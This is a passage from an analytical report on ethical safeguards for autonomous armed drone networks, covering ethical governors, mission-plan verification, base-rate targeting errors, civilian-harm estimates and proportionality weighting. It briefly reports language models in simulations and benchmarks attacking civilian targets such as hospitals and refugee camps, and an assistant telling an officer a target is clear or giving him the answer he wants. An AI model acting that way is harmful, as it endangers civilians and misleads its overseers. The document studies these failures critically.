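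The adaptor responds more to whether harm was unexpected than to the harm itself. If the governor had predicted both deaths and the damage, the robot's own assessment would have added no points. The points also depend on the mission's importance, since the same unexpected deaths would add only 38.5 on a mission of high importance.

A single result is also a poor test of a prediction. Suppose the estimate gave a strike on the lorry a one in ten chance of killing four people. If four people die, the adaptor treats the estimate as wrong, although it may have been right. If the real chance was five in ten and everyone happened to survive, the adaptor records no problem.

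The adaptor also depends on someone finding the dead. In Arkin's example, ground forces reported the two noncombatants, but Drone 4's camera might not show deaths inside the flats. And if the deaths resulted from a fusion node's false report that the flats were empty, switching off Drone 4's missiles would not stop that node from sending false reports to other aircraft. The adaptor is still useful because it reduces the robot's power to do harm when events show that something has gone wrong, even if nobody yet knows what.

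### Checking the mission plan before launch

*Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2022), by engineers at the Naval Postgraduate School, divides a robot's control into three levels modelled on a ship's crew. The execution level carries out single commands, such as setting a rudder angle, as a junior sailor would. The tactical level combines commands into tasks, such as searching an area. The strategic level directs the tasks, as a captain does, and most ethical checks belong there.

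A mission at the strategic level is a chart of goals. Each goal can end because it succeeds, because it fails, or because the robot detects that continuing would violate an ethical constraint. Only a final failure counts, so an engine that needs a second attempt to start does not end the goal. Brutzman and his co-authors separate failure from an imminent violation because they often call for different responses. For example, a drone that cannot find a lorry can return home, but if it finds the lorry and sees children beside it, it should report them.

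A plan for the lorry might look like this:

| Goal | After success | After failure | If a violation is imminent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Find the lorry | Goal 2 | Goal 6 | Goal 6 |
| 2. Confirm a launcher with two kinds of sensor | Goal 3 | Goal 6 | Goal 5 |
| 3. Get an officer's approval | Goal 4 | Goal 6 | Goal 5 |
| 4. Strike | Goal 6 | Goal 6 | Goal 5 |
| 5. Hold fire and report | Goal 6 | Goal 6 | No force involved |
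| 6. Fly home | End | Abort | No force involved |

This plan has twelve routes to the flight home. Four of them include goal 4, and in all four the officer's approval comes before it. A computer can check every route before take-off, but nobody can check every situation in a city.

The school's software does this with an ontology, a formal vocabulary of things and the relations between them. In *Ethical Mission Definition and Execution for Maritime Unmanned Systems*, Brutzman, Davis and colleagues (2017) had already used one to check mission definitions. The ontology can show that the vehicles can carry out their goals, that at least one route completes the mission, and that no route breaks a constraint. Its "canIdentify" relation links a vehicle to the constraints whose violation it can recognise in time. If a planner assigned Drone 3 to watch for children, the check would reject the plan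 because Drone 3 carries only a radio receiver.

The proof depends on the relation stating that Drone 2 can recognise children in the street. A person enters this relation, and the ontology accepts it without testing Drone 2's camera at dusk. Brutzman and colleagues acknowledge that their work assumes a robot can interpret its situation well enough to recognise an imminent violation. The conditions that count as a violation are also outside the model, in text and diagrams for developers and commanders. Like the governor, the plan check depends on accurate information about the street.

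Brutzman et al. use the ontology language OWL, which treats missing information as unknown instead of false. If a rule requires every strike to have an approving officer and the plan names none, the software may infer that an unnamed officer exists instead of reporting an error. OWL also allows two names to refer to one thing. If a rule permits only one approving officer and the plan lists two, the software may conclude that they are the same person. They are exploring a different language, SHACL, to avoid these problems.

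The Naval Postgraduate School says the project aims to confirm that orders approved by people are coherent, precise and free of contradictions. This is useful even if the robots perceive their surroundings poorly. The school's presentation of the method includes an example underwater mission in which a vehicle that fails to collect a sample goes straight to recovery, but one that fails to find anything in the next area continues to its rendezvous. An officer can read these branches and object to any of them before launch. *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems*, a report for the weapons maker Raytheon, adds a simulation stage and applies the method to naval scenarios.

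A plan also fails when something happens that it has no branch for. The governor handles such events better because it tests each attack against fresh evidence, but it cannot show in advance that a mission has no dead ends. A network could use both, checking the plan at the command post before take-off and having a governor examine each strike the plan allows.

Lucas (2013), a philosopher at the same school, saw no need for machines to have anything like human moral thought. He argued that it would be far more feasible to build machines that work reliably and comply fully with international law. Both designs take that approach, which leaves the machine's perception as the hardest part of complying with the law.

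### Learned judgement

A system that learns from examples may recognise a surrender that no written rule describes. Brutzman and colleagues object to systems that learn from numerical rewards, because the reward for completing a mission can outweigh the reward for restraint, and it is hard to prove that this will never happen.

David Omand, a former director of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, once shared such doubts, but he writes in Engelsberg Ideas' *Drone warfare with a moral code*, adapted from a talk in June 2026, that recent advances in AI have changed his mind. In 2014 he chaired a commission on drones, which concluded that nobody could program autonomous weapons for ground operations to comply with the Geneva Conventions. It gave distinction and proportionality as examples of what software at the time could not handle.

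Omand's argument starts from the questions an officer asks before a strike, such as how certain the identification is, how many civilians may die and whether there is time to wait. He regards the answers as trade-offs between competing values. A trained system should be able to make the same trade-offs with weights that commanders have set. It could also record those weights so that others can inspect and improve them, which is rarely possible with a decision a soldier made in three seconds under fire. He adds that some attacks, such as a drone swarm approaching a warship, leave no time for a person to decide.

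Omand does not claim that a machine can be a moral agent, and he accepts that a crowded city is harder than a declared minefield. But he offers no experiment to show that a trained system can judge attacks well. His proposal to record the weights is also of limited help. Suppose the commander counts each civilian death three times as heavily as a soldier's, but the system wrongly estimates that nobody is in the flats. The weight then has no effect, because it multiplies an estimate of zero deaths. The record would show a humane weight, but the error would be in the trained model's estimate, and nobody can read the model's reasoning as they can read the weight. Weights also cannot replace the strict ban on attacking civilians.

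Critics of such systems object to the calculation itself. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that states may come to accept probabilities in place of legal assessment, which would weaken the protection of civilians. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026) traces the habit of quantifying targeting decisions to the Vietnam War and argues that relying too much on models could make civilian harm seem normal. The criticism also applies to Arkin's five-level table, even though it contains no machine learning. However, a lawyer can at least see the table's numbers and dispute them before the mission.

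### Experiments with language models

The easiest test of a language model is an openly unlawful request. Mavi, Găitan and Coronado gave eight models 322 requests that invited violations of the law of war, such as advice on targeting civilians. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) reports that the model that most often explained its refusals, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did so 80% of the time. This result shows little about harder cases such as the lorry, because an officer asking about it would not say that it might belong to a builder.

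*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested three models in a simulated air war. Each model played 30 runs of 14 turns. It controlled all six countries in a run and chose up to three actions per country each turn from a menu of 30. LLaMA-3.1 attacked at least one civilian target in about two-thirds of its runs, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini-2.5 in about a sixth. They averaged 3.47, 1.50 and 0.90 attacks on civilian targets per run, and only the difference between the LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5 averages was statistically reliable.

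These attacks were a small share of the choices, since the six countries could take up to 252 actions in a run. But the targets had menu labels such as "refugee camp" and "civilian hospital", so a governor with a list of five forbidden labels would have stopped every one. When the network already has a reliable label for a target, a written prohibition is safer than a model's judgement. A model can help only when the label is missing or doubtful, as with the lorry.

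The most detailed experiment is *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested nine models on 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945. The researchers removed the names of countries and places and asked each model for a course of action. Military lawyers had written checklists of the legal constraints in each scenario, and three language models used them to mark the answers. The compliance score is the share of legal constraints that a model's plan satisfied.

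Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest at 92.0%, and the other two large commercial models scored 88.5% and 85.0%. Three large open-weight models scored between 75.6% and 82.2%. Three models small enough that they might run on a drone scored between 31.0% and 38.5%, and they often authorised attacks on hospitals without mentioning that hospitals are protected. Models that recognised more constraints also respected more. Li and colleagues conclude that most violations came from failing to notice a constraint, though larger models may simply be better at both recognising and respecting constraints.

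The small models performed even worse after compression, which stores their internal numbers less precisely to save memory. Llama-3.2-3B fell from 31.0% to 7.5%. On a gaming laptop, it took about 27 seconds per decision before compression and 17 seconds after, far above the five-second limit the researchers had set for urgent decisions. When jamming cuts the link, Drone 4 can rely only on its own computer, which would have to run one of these small models because the models that might perform well are too large for the drone to carry.

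Poor information also made the large models' plans worse. Li and colleagues scored the tactical quality of each plan between 0 and 1. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 0.84 to 0.74 when they removed 40% of the information, and to 0.48 when they replaced the same share with contradictory reports. Models tended to pick one report and ignore the conflict instead of becoming more cautious. A fusion node would give a model this kind of conflict if Drone 1 reported "launcher" and Drone 2 reported "scaffolding". A rule that requires sensors to agree would prevent the system from firing in that case.

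Asking models to reason in writing before answering raised compliance by 3.8 percentage points on average. Checklists made a larger difference when models judged other models' plans. On 27 cases, five models agreed with human experts 88.9% of the time with the lawyers' checklists and 71.1% of the time without them. The checklists also reduced the share of lawful plans that the models wrongly condemned from 20.0% to 6.2%. The sample is small, but the results support having lawyers write the questions and a model help to answer them.

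The main scores warrant caution. All three models that marked the answers were also among the nine tested. The checklists turn proportionality into a list of items, so a high score may show skill at satisfying the list more than sound legal judgement. The tests took place in January and February 2026, and newer models may do better. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a set of questions from American military law and ethics rules in twelve categories, offers another way to compare models.

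Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) raises a different objection, that such tests reveal little about how people and models work together under pressure. A tired officer may accept a confident answer without checking it, and the model may give him the answer he wants. In The Hague's *AI in the battlefield*, Jonathan Kwik of the Asser Institute describes an assistant that reports a target clear of civilians when a family has just taken shelter there.

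A model could do less damage if it could only veto attacks. The governor would apply the written rules, and the model would look for reasons to stop a strike that had passed them. False alarms would block lawful strikes. If the model missed a strike it should have stopped, the result would be the same as without the model, unless people had become less careful because there was a second check. If both checks relied on the same false report about the flats, they would usually make the same mistake.

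### Soldiers and machines

Arkin defends the governor mainly by comparing robots with people. In *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009), he hopes for robots that can "perhaps act more humanely than humans" under great stress. Soldiers sometimes break rules they know, out of anger, fear or loyalty to their unit, and a governor has none of these motives. Arkin and colleagues also expect that machines will eventually perceive more than soldiers, because machines process data faster, carry more kinds of sensors and can draw on a network of other sensors.

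A governor can partly compensate for missing evidence. It can hold fire when certainty is too low, and Arkin's design allows the robot to manoeuvre for a better look. False evidence is the greater danger, because a lorry that the software wrongly labels a launcher with high certainty passes the same tests as a real launcher. More sensors reduce this risk if they make different mistakes, but not if several reports repeat the same guess, as can happen at the fusion node.

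People may also expect more of a machine than of a soldier. In a survey for Arkin's project, 66% of participants wanted higher ethical standards for robots than for soldiers. The typical participant was a well-educated American or Western European man in his twenties or thirties, so the figure does not represent the public or the people who live near the targets.

Suppose that in 1,000 decisions to attack, soldiers knowingly break the law 10 times and make 20 honest mistakes about the target. Over the same number of decisions, a machine with a governor commits no deliberate violations but makes 25 mistakes. The machine would have fewer violations in total, 25 compared with 30, even though it perceives targets less well, but it would have more than the soldiers if it made 35 mistakes.

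But a network can also use a governor to check human decisions. If the governor stopped all 10 deliberate violations, the soldiers would commit 20, fewer than the machine. It would probably miss some, because a soldier who wants revenge can give it false evidence by labelling a lorry as a launcher. If it missed half, the soldiers would commit 25 violations, the same as the machine. Arkin's demonstrations cannot show how many it would miss, because the simulator always gave the governor the correct target.

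## Judging targets and civilian harm in a city

A drone network flying over a real city has to identify each target from partial views, because there is no simulator to provide that information. It also has to estimate how many people an attack would kill.

### What a city hides

Walls, balconies and parked buses block a drone's view, and in a narrow street a camera may see the lorry only from directly above. Flying higher widens the view but loses detail. Because each object in a wide-area picture is so small, software finds objects mainly by their movement and can then estimate only a rough class from their size (Anneken, Burkart and colleagues, *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance*, 2025). A lorry that had already parked when Drone 1 arrived would be hard for such software to find.

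In one scenario from Anneken and his co-authors, who work for the German sensor maker Hensoldt and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, an enemy armoured vehicle stops beside a school. Their proposed assistant software advises that the vehicle is not a permitted target there. It then detects movement around the vehicle, but the camera is too far away and its resolution too low to identify the source. The software recommends sending a small drone, which finds wounded soldiers. The scenario illustrates a product idea and is not a test of it, but it shows how a closer look can change the legal assessment.

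Many things in a city serve both civilians and soldiers. A lorry might deliver cement by day and carry rockets at night, and one transformer might supply both a block of flats and an army radio mast. In 2000, a committee reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor at the ICTY, the United Nations war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. It noted that city planners rarely consider the possibility of war, so military objectives are often in crowded areas. It also said that a general label such as "government ministry" is not enough, because each target must itself meet the legal definition of a military objective. A constraint set that permits attacks on a whole class of buildings would not apply that test to each one.

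People also move during an attack. On 12 April 1999, a NATO aircraft many miles away launched a guided bomb at a railway bridge in Serbia. According to General Wesley Clark, then NATO's commander, the pilot was watching a five-inch screen and saw a passenger train less than a second before impact, too late to divert the bomb. The pilot then aimed a second bomb at the other end of the bridge. But the train had slid forward, hidden by smoke and cloud, and the second bomb hit it too. At least ten people died. A technical report by a German, Ekkehard Wenz, disputed Clark's account, arguing that the crew had considerably more time to react.

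The most useful evidence on how such deaths happen comes from Lewis and Ilachinski (2022), in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*. They work for CNA, an American research organisation that has analysed about 2,000 incidents. In Afghanistan, attackers had mistaken civilians for the target in about half the incidents. Commanders had assumed that civilians died because they were near a real target, so their early measures addressed the wrong problem and failed. After CNA's analysis led to new measures, civilian harm fell by 20% within a year, although CNA was judging the effect of its own advice.

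Even when the target was real, the attackers had usually not foreseen the harm. Some victims were inside buildings or vehicles where nobody had seen them, and others arrived after the estimate. Explosives stored at a target sometimes blew up and killed people beyond the reach of the weapon. This danger is obvious when the target is a lorry full of rockets. Follow-up strikes hit rescuers because nobody had properly repeated the estimate after the first strike. Drone 4 carries two missiles, so its software should treat the second as a new attack.

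The wording of orders mattered as well. In 2009, commanders in Afghanistan told their forces to limit air strikes on residential compounds and other places where civilians were likely to die. Forces took more care over compounds, but several strikes hit gatherings of people in the open until commanders issued clearer guidance. Software with a rule that mentioned only buildings would make the same mistake every time.

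### How often a flagged lorry is a launcher

Suppose 1,000 lorries are in the district and 10 of them carry launchers. A detector finds 95% of the launchers and wrongly flags 5% of the other lorries. On average, the results look like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launcher | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| No launcher | 49.5 | 940.5 | 990 |
| Total | 59 | 941 | 1,000 |

Only 9.5 of the 59 flagged lorries carry launchers, so a flagged lorry is a launcher about 16% of the time. The same result follows from Bayes' rule, which combines the detector's error rates with the proportion of launchers:

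(0.95 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.16

A force that attacked every flagged lorry would hit about five harmless ones for each launcher. A detector that found all 10 launchers but still flagged 5% of harmless lorries would raise the share of flagged lorries that are launchers only to 17%. To reach the commander's minimum certainty of 0.90 while still finding 95% of launchers, the detector would have to flag only about 0.1% of harmless lorries, roughly a fiftieth of the current rate. A second sensor of a different kind could also help if it makes different mistakes.

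How often a flag is correct depends on the proportion of lorries carrying launchers as well as on the detector. If intelligence narrows the search to a few streets where one lorry in five carries a launcher, a flag from the same detector is correct about 83% of the time. But somebody has to estimate that proportion, and it may change an hour later if the launcher crews drive away. An analyst can't estimate it by counting flags, because the earlier 59 flags would suggest that about 6% of the lorries carry launchers, six times the real share.

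This casts doubt on the certainty of 0.93 that led the governor to permit a strike on the lorry. Suppose engineers set up the perception software with pictures in which half the lorries carried launchers, and its scores are accurate for that mix. A score of 0.93 then means odds of about 13 to 1 in favour of a launcher. In the district, the odds before anyone looks are 1 to 99. The same picture raises them to about 13 to 99, a probability of about 12%. The governor would still permit the strike because 0.93 is above its threshold of 0.90, even though the lorry is probably harmless.

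A correct identification can also be transferred to the wrong vehicle. Lewis and Ilachinski describe cases in which a threatening vehicle and a civilian one swapped places without the observers noticing. If a launcher drives under a railway bridge and a builder's lorry comes out, the tracking software may give the lorry the launcher's label and its high certainty.

Lewis and Ilachinski suggest software that warns operators when a tracked vehicle no longer seems to be the same one, or when it detects a red cross or red crescent they have missed. The Australian armed forces have tested the second idea in the field. Using an imperfect detector to raise these alarms is safer than using it to choose targets, because a false alarm delays an attack instead of starting one. In 2022, however, Lewis and Ilachinski saw no sign that armed forces were seeking equipment because it would protect civilians.

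### Warning people and watching their reactions

Software can compare a lorry in a camera image with pictures of launchers, but it cannot identify hostile intent this way. *Urban Reconnaissance through Supervised Autonomy*, from the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, describes a programme called URSA that was meant to distinguish hostile people from innocent ones before American troops met them. The system would provoke a reaction from people to obtain evidence of their intent. Humans would still make the final decision on how to respond.

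GCN (2018), a news site about government technology, reported an example from DARPA in which a person walks towards an American base away from the usual footpaths. A drone plays a warning through a loudspeaker. The person runs into a building and leaves by another door. The system recognises them and sends a second drone, which finds them heading for the restricted area again, sets off a non-lethal flash-bang at a safe distance and gives a sterner warning. A third drone flies in front of them and shines an eye-safe laser dot on them. Their walk and direction don't change, so the system alerts a human supervisor and sends a summary of the warnings and responses.

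DARPA planned 36 months of work in two phases and offered up to $22 million for the first. According to Defense One's *Here's the Key Innovation in DARPA AI Project* (2019), the program's manager, Lieutenant Colonel Philip Root, consulted ethicists before hiring any technical contractors and planned to begin testing in fiscal year 2021. He wanted to copy a traffic checkpoint "in the wild". At a real checkpoint, he explained in Defense One's *Can AI and autonomous systems detect hostile intent?* (2019), soldiers may have 15 seconds to decide whether a van approaching at 55 miles per hour is full of explosives or children. The driver's response to a stop sign or a flare gives them some evidence.

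Lewis and Ilachinski report that American forces in Iraq caused more than 500 civilian casualties in the first half of 2005 when they fired on people who seemed threatening at checkpoints or near convoys. Soldiers misread drivers' behaviour and often fired from much further away than self-defence required. Casualties fell sharply after the forces changed their procedures. A drone could give soldiers more time to decide, but it would not make a driver's reaction easier to interpret.

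Root raised most of the objections to URSA himself. He said that after repeated warnings in a street, "Anyone left would then have hostile intent," but he also acknowledged that people might be deaf, might not have heard, or might have a good reason to be outside. An innocent person might throw a stone at a drone that flew in their face. He noted that in real interrogations, angry suspects are often innocent. He had little data on how people respond to drones, worried that the flights might terrorise the population, and was not convinced that the method would work.

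Repeating a warning helps less than it seems to, because people who can't hear or understand the first warning will probably miss the later ones too. Suppose 5 of 1,000 people outdoors are hostile, and 80% of hostile people and 10% of the others keep walking after each warning. After one warning, only about 4% of those still walking are hostile. If everyone's response to each warning were independent of the last, three warnings would raise that share to 72%. But if 20 of the innocent people are deaf or don't understand the language, and keep walking after all three warnings, the share is only about 11%. The laser dot in DARPA's example is a sensible attempt to reach people who can't hear, though it may frighten them into running.

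Ignoring a warning does not turn a civilian into a lawful target. Someone may stay outside to look for a child or because their home is unsafe, and if there is doubt, the law still presumes they are a civilian. Complying is also little proof that someone is harmless, since an attacker who knows the procedure can walk indoors and wait. People's responses to warnings are most useful for deciding where to look next, which fits Root's plan to rely on autonomy while suspicion is low and bring in a person as it rises.

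Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, one of URSA's ethics advisers, was comfortable with automation that presents facts but less comfortable with automation that makes judgements. The two are hard to separate in practice. "Ignored three warnings" is a fact, but a supervisor who isn't also told that a generator was running nearby will probably draw the wrong conclusion. In a description of another urban project, quoted by The Sociable, DARPA called human inference "our most reliable method" of recognising threats, despite people's biases and poor memories.

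### Adding up the expected deaths

An analyst at the command post now estimates the harm from a strike on the lorry in the early evening. All the figures are invented.

Three people are walking past, and each has a 0.1 chance of dying from the strike, which gives 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 expected deaths. The stairwell of the flats is usually empty, but residents shelter there when they hear firing, and no sensor can see inside. The analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that 20 people are in it, each with a 0.2 chance of dying, which adds 0.1 × 20 × 0.2 = 0.4 expected deaths. The total is 0.7, below the commander's limit of 1.0, so the harm limit does not block the strike.

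But the figure of 0.7 expected deaths is an average of two cases. If the stairwell is empty, the expected number is 0.3. There is a one in ten chance that 20 people are inside, and then it is 0.3 + 20 × 0.2 = 4.3, far over the limit. A commander who saw both cases might send someone to check the stairwell, while one who saw only 0.7 would have no reason to.

The 10% is also the least reliable number in the calculation. Raising it to 17.5% would bring the total to 1.0, and nobody watching from the air could tell a 10% chance from a 20% one. Lewis and Ilachinski suggest software that compares the images used for an estimate with newer ones and reports differences, such as extra cars outside a building. More cars outside the flats would be a reason to raise the 10%, though they would not show whether anyone was on the stairs.

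A second rule could forbid any strike with at least a 5% chance of a situation with more than 2.0 expected deaths. That rule would stop this strike. It has to test the combined chance of all such situations. If the building had three stairwells, each with an independent 4% chance of holding 20 people, software that tested them separately would find no chance as high as 5%, although the chance that at least one was occupied would be about 12%.

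The bombing of Yugoslavia shows how unevenly civilian harm can be spread across strikes. The ICTY committee accepted a figure of about 500 civilian deaths, and NATO reported releasing 23,614 bombs and missiles, or about 0.02 deaths per weapon. Yet Human Rights Watch, whose count the committee used, found that 12 of the 90 deadly incidents accounted for nearly two-thirds of the deaths. Nobody could have told from the campaign average how many civilians a single strike, such as one on a railway bridge, might kill.

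Warnings can change the estimate too. One message that Root proposed for URSA's drones would advise people to go to the nearest building. If the three passers-by followed that advice into the stairwell, the risk to each would rise from 0.1 to 0.2, and the total would rise from 0.7 to 1.0. Software that counted only visible people would report a lower risk because the street would look empty.

The estimate of 0.7 also depends on the lorry being a launcher and the two men in its cab being soldiers. If they are builders, the strike will almost certainly kill two more civilians. If the probability that the lorry is a launcher is 0.93, the risk of misidentification adds 0.07 × 2 = 0.14 expected deaths. If the probability is 0.16, as in the base-rate calculation, the risk adds about 1.7, for a total of 2.4. Mistaken identity caused about half the incidents in Afghanistan, so an estimate that excludes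 it omits a major source of harm. Even when it is included, a low total would not justify attacking a doubtful target.

### Deaths that come later

The calculation so far counts only immediate deaths. Suppose the strike would also break a pump that supplies clean water to 3,000 people, and each week without it raises every person's risk of dying by 1 in 10,000. One week without the pump adds 0.3 expected deaths and brings the total to exactly 1.0, which the commander's limit still allows. Two weeks add 0.6 and bring it to 1.3, which the limit forbids. Whether the limit allows the strike therefore depends on how quickly engineers can find a spare part and reach the street under fire, which none of the four drones can measure.

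Damage to the power supply has similar effects. If the blast cuts electricity to the clinic 104 metres away, the protected-site ban does not cover the harm, because the lorry is outside the zone and the clinic's walls are intact. Patients who rely on electrical equipment may die. Others may die later because the clinic has closed, and the cameras over the district will not show that the strike on the lorry led to their deaths.

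Whoever judges proportionality has to decide how far ahead in time and how far from the strike to count civilian harm. The ICTY committee listed this "standard of measurement in time or space" among the unresolved questions about proportionality. The legal scholar Françoise Hampson, whom the committee quotes, suggested that if evidence of damage to civilian infrastructure showed a need to refine the law, the definition of a military objective could take account of the likely cumulative effect on civilians. Planners would then consider the pump and the clinic earlier, when deciding what counts as a target.

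A designer who leaves out later deaths because nobody can estimate them precisely is in effect estimating them at zero. Giving a rough range would be more honest. The range could also trigger a referral to someone who knows the water system, even if it never became precise enough to set an automatic limit. The Red Cross committee has warned that the effects of autonomous weapons are difficult to predict and limit, which makes it harder to comply with the rules that protect civilians, Anews reported in November 2026.

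### Harm and advantage have no common unit

Under the treaty, whether civilian deaths are excessive depends on the expected military advantage, so even a perfect estimate of the deaths would not settle the question. A programmer might try to compare the two as a ratio, but someone would have to invent a score for military advantage because, unlike deaths, it has no natural unit.

Suppose the brigade can strike either the launcher, with 0.7 expected civilian deaths, or a radio mast elsewhere, with 0.3. One officer gives the launcher 7 points for military advantage and the mast 2. That is 0.10 expected deaths per point for the launcher and 0.15 for the mast, so the launcher looks like the better target. Another officer also thinks the launcher is more valuable but gives it 5 points and the mast 4. The ratios are then 0.14 for the launcher and 0.075 for the mast, so the mast looks better. The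 officers agree on which target is more valuable and on the expected deaths, yet dividing deaths by points reverses the ranking. Dividing works only if the points measure how much more valuable one target is than another, and the law provides no such scale.

As in the earlier weighting example, military value could be measured in soldiers' lives saved when the launcher is about to fire on the army camp. That measure would not help with a bridge or a command post, whose military value may depend on next week's battle.

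The ICTY committee considered this comparison "between unlike quantities and values" the main difficulty with the rule. It doubted that a human rights lawyer and an experienced commander would assign the same values to military advantage and civilian harm, or that commanders from different countries would always agree in close cases. It proposed using the judgement of a "reasonable military commander", and thought such commanders would still agree in many cases that the harm was clearly disproportionate. One of its easy examples was bombing a refugee camp because people there are knitting socks for soldiers.

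Later research gives reason to doubt how far the agreement extends. *Unreliable Protection* (2020) reports an experiment with legal and moral experts in 11 countries, military officers in two, and laypeople. The experts and officers, unlike the laypeople, responded well to the factors that ought to matter, but neither group reached reasonable agreement in its judgements. *In Bello Proportionality*, a philosophical follow-up, argues that such wide disagreement casts serious doubt on experts' ability to give practical guidance. It proposes approaching proportionality through virtue ethics, which starts from a decision-maker's character. That approach may have merits for training officers, but it doesn't give programmers anything to calculate.

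The disagreement described in *Unreliable protection* also makes it hard to train a machine by example. If some qualified people label an attack "excessive" and others label it "acceptable", the trained system will learn the views of whoever supplied most of the labels, or an average view that none of them holds.

The commander's limit of 1.0 avoids the division because it leaves out military advantage. Software could go a little further and forbid attacks that nearly all reasonable commanders would reject. Close cases would still need a judgement that somebody can explain and defend.

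### Weights from simulated scenarios

Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, try to obtain the missing weights from data. In their scenario, a commander uses a computer to simulate far more situations than people could judge one by one. People would choose the ethical measures beforehand, software would weight them, and people would then pick a course of action. Akay and colleagues assume that good measures already exist, including one for proportionality.

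Akay and colleagues give the example of an autonomous weapon facing enemy armoured vehicles. They use two measures: force protection, which represents the military advantage of attacking, and proportionality, which is higher when an attack is ethically easier to permit. The weapon meets many situations in each of two scenarios. Protecting the force is the more prominent concern in scenario 1, while scenario 2 is ethically more complex. Akay and colleagues drew 1,200 values from a distribution instead of running a full simulation, with 300 values for each measure in each scenario. The averages were 15 for force protection and 4 for proportionality in scenario 1, and 8 and 10 in scenario 2.

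They take the weights from the variance, a measure of how widely the values spread around their average. For force protection, the variance was 7.0 in scenario 1 and 2.5 in scenario 2, so the two scenarios account for 74% and 26% of the total. For proportionality, the variances were 1.0 and 4.0, or 20% and 80%. Three methods then turn these shares into weights:

- The entropy method gives a measure more weight the more evenly its variance is divided between the scenarios.
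- The forecast method compares the shares with an expert's forecast and gives more weight to the measure that differs more from it. The expert had forecast 70% and 30% for force protection, and 10% and 90% for proportionality.
- The difference method compares each measure's entropy with that of the other measures.

Each scenario's score is the sum of its averages multiplied by their weights. A higher score means the scenario is more favourable for using the weapon.

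| Method | Weight on force protection | Weight on proportionality | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.54 | 0.46 | 9.94 | 8.92 |
| Forecast | 0.07 | 0.93 | 4.77 | 9.86 |
| Difference | 0.50 | 0.50 | 9.5 | 9.0 |

Scenario 1 ranks first under two methods and scenario 2 under the third. The ranking changes when the weight on force protection passes about 0.46, so the result depends on the choice of formula. Akay and colleagues conclude that the process needs human judgement, supplied through the expert's forecast.

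The formulas also have problems. Akay and colleagues say that a measure should count for less if its variance is similar everywhere, but the entropy method gives such a measure the most weight. With only two measures, the difference method always produces equal weights. The forecast method gives a measure more weight the further its results are from the expert's forecast. If the expert had correctly forecast the 20% and 80% for proportionality, proportionality would have had zero weight, and the software would have ranked the scenarios by force protection alone.

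The problem of a common scale also arises here, because the method requires every value to lie between 0 and 1, but the published averages run from 4 to 15. Doubling all the proportionality values would leave the entropy method's weights unchanged, because the shares of variance would stay the same. But it would reverse the ranking, with scenario 2 scoring about 13.5 and scenario 1 about 11.8. Akay and colleagues accept that their weights differ from subjective importance, but they assume that a decision-maker has already approved each measure's range as a reflection of its importance. On that assumption, a person makes the moral judgement by approving the range, and the spread of the data can distort that judgement.

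Variance does have a narrower use, which is to show whether the death toll can help anyone choose between the available courses of action. If all of them would kill about the same number of people, it can't. Akay and colleagues go further and write that casualties which remain high in all scenarios "should be given less weight". Suppose Drone 4 could attack the lorry from three directions, with 4.1, 4.2 and 4.3 expected civilian deaths. The differences are too small to be a good reason for choosing a direction, but about four expected deaths from any direction is a strong reason not to fire. A weighting based only on differences among the strikes would leave out that reason, because it doesn't include a comparison with holding fire.

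Akay and colleagues designed the method mainly for testing, where it could direct a simulator towards situations worth examining and a person still makes the final choice. They also suggest that an autonomous system could derive its own weights and then decide whether to fire. Their example offers little support for doing so in a city, because it assumes that no known civilians are in the area and that the target recognition is trustworthy. If Drone 4 used such weights only to rank strikes that had already passed every prohibition, the worst result would be choosing the more harmful of two permitted strikes.

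## Where the ethical function sits in the network

Drone 4's governor can test only the strikes that Drone 4 proposes, using the information that has reached it. The rest of the network can send Drone 4 a false report, an old map or a permission based on facts that have changed. Engineers can put the ethical function in the command post, put a copy on every armed drone, or divide the rules between the command post and the drones.

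### Command post, drone or both

A function at the command post can use the reports from all the drones, the no-strike list, the officers' approvals and the record of earlier strikes. Its weakness is delay. If a picture takes two seconds to arrive, the check takes one second and the answer takes another second to travel back, the picture is four seconds old when the drone receives the answer. A child running at three metres a second covers 12 metres in that time.

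The effect of losing radio contact depends on whether the command post sends permissions or vetoes. If Drone 4 needs permission before it can fire, a broken link leaves it unable to attack. If it can fire unless it receives a veto, a broken link removes the check, because the aircraft's software cannot tell a lost veto from no veto. Permissions are therefore the safer design. In both designs, a single fault at the command post can affect the whole mission. For example, if an analyst enters the wrong street for the clinic, none of the armed drones will treat the clinic as protected.

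A function on board Drone 4 might check a picture in 0.2 seconds, while the child runs 60 centimetres, and it still works when an enemy jams the radio. But the drone's camera shows only one side of the lorry, its map has not been updated since take-off, and the drone has no record of what other aircraft have just hit. A damaged camera endangers only the people near that drone's targets. A programming mistake is worse because every drone carries a copy of it, so ten drones with the same poor test for surrender will all misread the same gesture.

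A divided function puts each check where the necessary information is:

| Check | Place | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Officer's approval, no-strike list, mission limit | Command post | They depend on records from the whole mission |
| Identification by two kinds of sensor | Fusion node | It depends on where each report came from |
| People near the lorry, the lorry's position, direction of attack | Drone 4 | They can change in the last seconds |

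The command post then sends Drone 4 a permit listing the conditions of the approval. The permit for the lorry might allow one missile from the south before 18:42, if the lorry is within five metres of its recorded position and no more than three people are within 30 metres. Drone 4's software tests each condition just before release and holds fire if a condition fails or it cannot run the test. If contact breaks after the permit arrives, Drone 4 can still use it until 18:42, but the command post can no longer withdraw it. A later expiry time makes the drone more useful under jamming, but it also leaves more time for the facts to change after the approval.

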